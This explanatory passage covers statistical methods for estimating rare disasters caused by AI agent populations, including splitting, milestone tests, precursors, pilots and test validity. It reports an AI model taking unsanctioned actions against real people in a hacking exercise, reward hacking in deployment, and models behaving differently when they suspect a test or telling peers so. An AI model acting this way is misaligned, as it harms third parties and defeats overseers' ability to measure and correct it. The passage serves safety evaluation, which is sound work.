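If N runs each have a 0.1 chance of reaching the next level, the squared relative error of the observed share is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N), or 9/N. Under ideal conditions the errors at different levels are independent, so the total for six levels is 54/N. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 in all. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of runs needed for direct simulation at 100 divided by the probability, which is 100 million for a probability of one in a million. If each agent used $1 of computing per run, testing a population of 1,000 would cost about $32 million by splitting and $100 billion by direct simulation.

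Less precise estimates need far fewer runs. For a 1-in-a-million event, splitting takes only about 1,300 runs at a relative error of 50%, and an operator may only need an answer within a factor of two or three. Splitting saves less for more common events. A 1-in-100 event at 10% error takes 3,600 runs with two levels, compared with 9,900 without splitting.

The evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which scores will give steps of 0.1. Adaptive versions set each level during the test, for example at the score that the top 10% of runs reach. Cérou and Guyader (2014) proved in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that this is as precise as using the best fixed levels. Unlike importance sampling, splitting leaves the simulated system unchanged, an advantage that *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) emphasises.

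### Resumable states and a useful score

To restart a run partway through, an evaluator has to save everything that affects what happens next, including each agent's context and memory, unread messages, files and the state of every tool. This is feasible in a sandbox but not when agents use live services, because the evaluator can't restore a bank's systems or another company's website to an earlier state. Copies restarted from the same state also have to diverge, which they won't do if every agent always chooses the most likely next token and nothing else in the environment is random.

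The score has to rise as a run gets closer to disaster. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) calls this score an importance function, where a higher value suggests a greater chance of reaching the rare event from that state. It warns about disasters that depend on timing, such as an alarm that breaks after the inspection that would have caught it but before the emergency. Money lost so far would be a similarly poor score, because splitting would discard as harmless the runs in which agents have stolen credentials but not yet used them.

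A poor score can produce a precise-looking estimate that is far too low. Suppose the gradual takeover occurs in one run in a million, but in another ten runs in a million all the agents fail at once without warning. The first 5,400 runs have only a 5% chance of including a sudden failure, so most evaluators would report a risk of about one in a million when it is 11 in a million. This is a serious weakness for agents that share a model, since a shared fault may well give no warning.

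Shared ancestry also makes the ideal figure of 32,000 optimistic. If most of the runs at the last level descend from two or three of the original 5,400, they contain much less information than the same number of independent runs would. Evaluators can check for this by counting distinct ancestors and by repeating the whole procedure.

### Splitting with language models

Researchers have used splitting on single language models. Parulekar and Liu applied it to the activations of very small ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed only to send prompts and read the responses. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often 12 models produce extremely long answers and how often ten of those models produce extremely repetitive ones. Answer length is an ideal score because it rises gradually and is trivial to measure.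 But they made the prompts by converting random numbers into words using another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied a lot with the choice of that model. They say their results are for controlled comparison and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

Few harms have such a convenient score. Wang and colleagues built one for jailbreaks from the internal activations of a safety classifier. It measures how close a conversation is to known failures. Their estimates differed from reference values by an average of 2.6% when at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the true accuracy is unclear. The method also needs labelled examples of failures, which an evaluator may not have for a disaster that has never happened. They call this a "fleet-level" estimate, but their fleet consists of many users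 querying one model.

No published study appears to have used splitting to estimate harm in a population of language-model agents, but *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a similar method to improve performance. It runs many copies of an agent in parallel and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of stronger ones. The same method could copy the most dangerous runs instead.

A more common shortcut is to start agents from prepared states. Evaluators divide a dangerous task into milestones, place an agent at the start of each and test whether it can reach the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a record without any successes implies about repeated attempts. With B attempts and a small success probability p at each of k milestones, the chance of completing the task is about Bpᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start,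 and about (Bp)ᵏ/k! if the agent keeps its progress.

Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure can make a large difference. Suppose an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. We can then say with 97.5% confidence that its probability of completing the task is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts if every failure resets the task (185 with a computer-assisted bound), but over only ten attempts if progress is kept. An agent with persistent memory, or a population whose members save partial results for each other, is closer to the case where progress is kept.

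The calculation assumes that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was from the prepared state. Testing the milestones separately doesn't check this. Suppose an agent can pass either milestone of a two-step task only when a hidden condition holds, and then always passes both. If the condition holds in 1% of deployments, separate tests would show a 1% success rate at each step, and multiplying the rates would give one in 10,000, but the true probability is one in 100. Splitting can avoid this error because it restarts from states that earlier runs reached, so the hidden condition carries over if the evaluator saves it with the rest of the state.

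### Near misses and incident records

The early steps of a disaster sometimes occur in real operations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews mishaps at power plants and estimates the probability that each would have led to reactor core damage. If that probability is at least one in a million, the mishap counts as a precursor. The arithmetic is the same as in splitting, with the first factor coming from actual events and the rest from engineering models.

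Suppose a company's agents propose 200 prohibited payments in a year, and a filter that misses one in 1,000 blocks them all. At that rate, an average of 0.2 a year would get through. If the proposals are unrelated, it would be unusual for two to get through in one year. But if all 200 copy the same wording, the filter will probably catch either all of them or none, so about one year in 1,000 would have 200 prohibited payments. An operator therefore needs to know how many distinct causes the blocked proposals had, as well as how many were blocked.

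Some AI tests have unintentionally produced precursors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate in that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 36%. The runs provide little basis for estimating the rate in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and few tasks involve hacking. But the rate in the exercise is high enough to justify working out what would have turned such an action into a disaster, and how likely that was.

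A count of precursors leaves out any that the search fails to find. Anthropic's first search, in which an AI agent looked for relevant transcripts, overlooked a set with internet access and so missed one of the four intrusions the company later disclosed. A broader search flagged 9.2 million transcripts containing signs such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Claude would not have reviewed a harmful action that left none of those signs.

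Public incident databases have a worse selection problem, because people are more likely to report large losses than small ones. Suppose the chance of a loss exceeding x falls as 1/x² (ξ = 0.5), and the chance that someone reports a loss doubles each time the loss quadruples. The share of reported losses above x then falls only as 1/x^1.5, so an analyst would estimate ξ at about 0.67. Companies that settle their worst failures in private would bias the estimate downward. One fault can also generate hundreds of reports, which an analyst should count as one event when estimating how often faults occur.

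Incident narratives rarely record exposure, so Pan, Hong and Xie use them only to classify causes. The narratives are also a good source of ideas for what to simulate.

### Pilots and stress scenarios

Releasing agents gradually provides evidence under real conditions while limiting any damage. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simple simulations to a realistic sandbox, then to a small pilot with extra human oversight, and finally to full deployment with monitoring. If results at one stage contradict those from the previous stage, the operator should find out why before continuing.

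A long, small pilot is better at detecting shared faults than a short, large one. Ten agents running for 100 days accumulate as many agent-days as 1,000 agents running for one day. But if a shared fault occurs on 1% of days, the long pilot has a 63% chance of encountering it, and the short one has a 1% chance. However, a pilot with ten agents can't produce a cascade through 500. Reid and colleagues point out that close supervision can also hide coordination failures that would appear once the supervisors step back.

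In a stress scenario, the evaluator deliberately causes a rare event and measures the severity of the resulting loss, for example by inserting a malfunctioning agent, cutting off a shared tool or giving agents contradictory goals. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 runs, and the standard deviation of its damage equals the mean, estimating the average damage per fault to within 10% would take about a million ordinary runs, but only 100 if the evaluator triggers the fault each time. Reid and colleagues consider such interventions better suited to exploring tail risks than many repetitions under normal conditions.

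The probability still has to come from somewhere else, as it does in an insurer's catastrophe model. An operator without a credible estimate can instead calculate how rare the scenario would have to be for its expected harm to be acceptable. If a scenario causes a loss of $20 million and the operator can accept $2,000 a day in expected harm from it, the scenario must occur at most once in 10,000 days on average. The operator can then check whether there is good reason to believe it is that rare. There clearly isn't if the scenario is an outage at a provider that has already had two this year.

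### How closely tests match deployment

Thousands of runs in an unrealistic sandbox will give a precise estimate of the wrong distribution. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation where Reid and colleagues work, centres its advice on validity. In its 2025 report, the institute considers, among other things, whether a test covers the relevant cases, measures the intended behaviour and predicts what happens in deployment. No single test can satisfy all of these criteria, so the institute recommends looking for agreement between several kinds of evidence. It also warns that a more detailed simulation may be harder to match to a particular deployment, even if it looks more realistic.

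The institute's August 2026 report, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. An organisation that controls every agent can copy the whole system into a sandbox. When several organisations share a platform, each knows only how its own agents are configured unless the others disclose theirs. The open internet has no central authority, and failures there can appear at the scale of the whole population. An evaluator has to guess what most of that population looks like, so tests are least realistic in the setting where the possible losses are probably largest.

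For single models, researchers can check a simulation against what happened later. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user message and had a new OpenAI model write the next response. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these responses with the rate after the model's release. Across 60 comparisons, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

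The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a form of reward hacking (gaming a training objective instead of doing the intended task), but the rate in use was 35.2 per 100,000. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that depend on outside data. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

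This gives some basis for choosing the safety factor that Reid and colleagues propose, by which an evaluator multiplies the failure rate in a simulation to estimate the rate in deployment. A factor of five would have covered most of these errors but not the worst. If a test has no failures, any multiple of the observed rate is zero, so the evaluator could multiply the upper bound from the rule of three instead. An error in frequency also affects a far quantile less than it affects expected harm. If every large loss is ten times as common in deployment as in the simulation, expected harm from those losses is ten times as high, but a far quantile is about 1.6 times as high at ξ = 0.2 and 3.2 times as high at ξ = 0.5.

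Replaying conversations would be harder for a population. Williams and colleagues needed only the next response, but in a cascade agents respond to one another many times. Once one agent writes something different, the other agents' logged replies no longer fit, and the evaluator has to simulate everything that follows. Companies that simulate longer interactions already have trouble with tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations, which take under ten minutes. In these simulations, tools that would change customer records return invented responses. The screening caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration, but the paper presents it as a way to guide development, not as a perfect reproduction of real use.

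### Changing conditions and adaptive attackers

The distribution of losses can also change before anyone has measured it. If each day of deployment counts as one population run, the 7,100 runs needed to estimate a 99.9% quantile would take more than 19 years. A developer that updates its model every two months would get about 60 runs from each version. Pooling versions gives a larger sample, but the evaluator must be able to justify assuming that their tails are alike.

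Even a fixed model's failure rates can change as users bring it different work. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this. Reweighting the results can correct for a new mix of tasks, but not for tasks that were missing from every run.

An attacker who succeeds against one agent can repeat the attack against every other agent that shares the model, so losses on successive days are neither independent nor drawn from a stable distribution. Reporting harm for several assumed levels of attack therefore makes more sense than giving one figure for the tail. Wang and colleagues do something similar by stating the share of users who are attackers. The tests still need attackers who adapt during the run, because a fixed list of old attacks may be harmless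 to a system whose developers have seen the list.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that believes its situation is real. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, and cheema distinguishes awareness of evaluation from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it. A perfectly invariant model could recognise every test without making the results misleading.

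If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, more test runs won't correct the estimate of harm. Suppose an agent does serious harm once in 1,000 runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the measured rate will be one in 25,000, and a larger sample will only estimate that figure more precisely.

The error can be even larger for cascades. Suppose each failure would trigger two more in deployment, but 96% of agents in the test suspect that they are being tested and refuse to pass the failure on. The reproduction number R falls from 2 to 0.08, so nearly every cascade in the test ends at once, whereas most cascades in deployment would grow until something stopped them. Agents could also tell each other that the situation looks like a test, which would make the remaining 4% less likely to behave as they would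 in deployment.

Basing simulations on real conversations may make models less likely to recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues found that models labelled such simulations as tests about as rarely as they did real use, and much less often than they did conventional evaluations. It is unclear whether this would hold for a large sandbox of agents and simulated tools.

Belief in a simulation can also make a model more harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people through their software supply chain. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The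 researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because a model that wrongly believes it is in one can do real damage.
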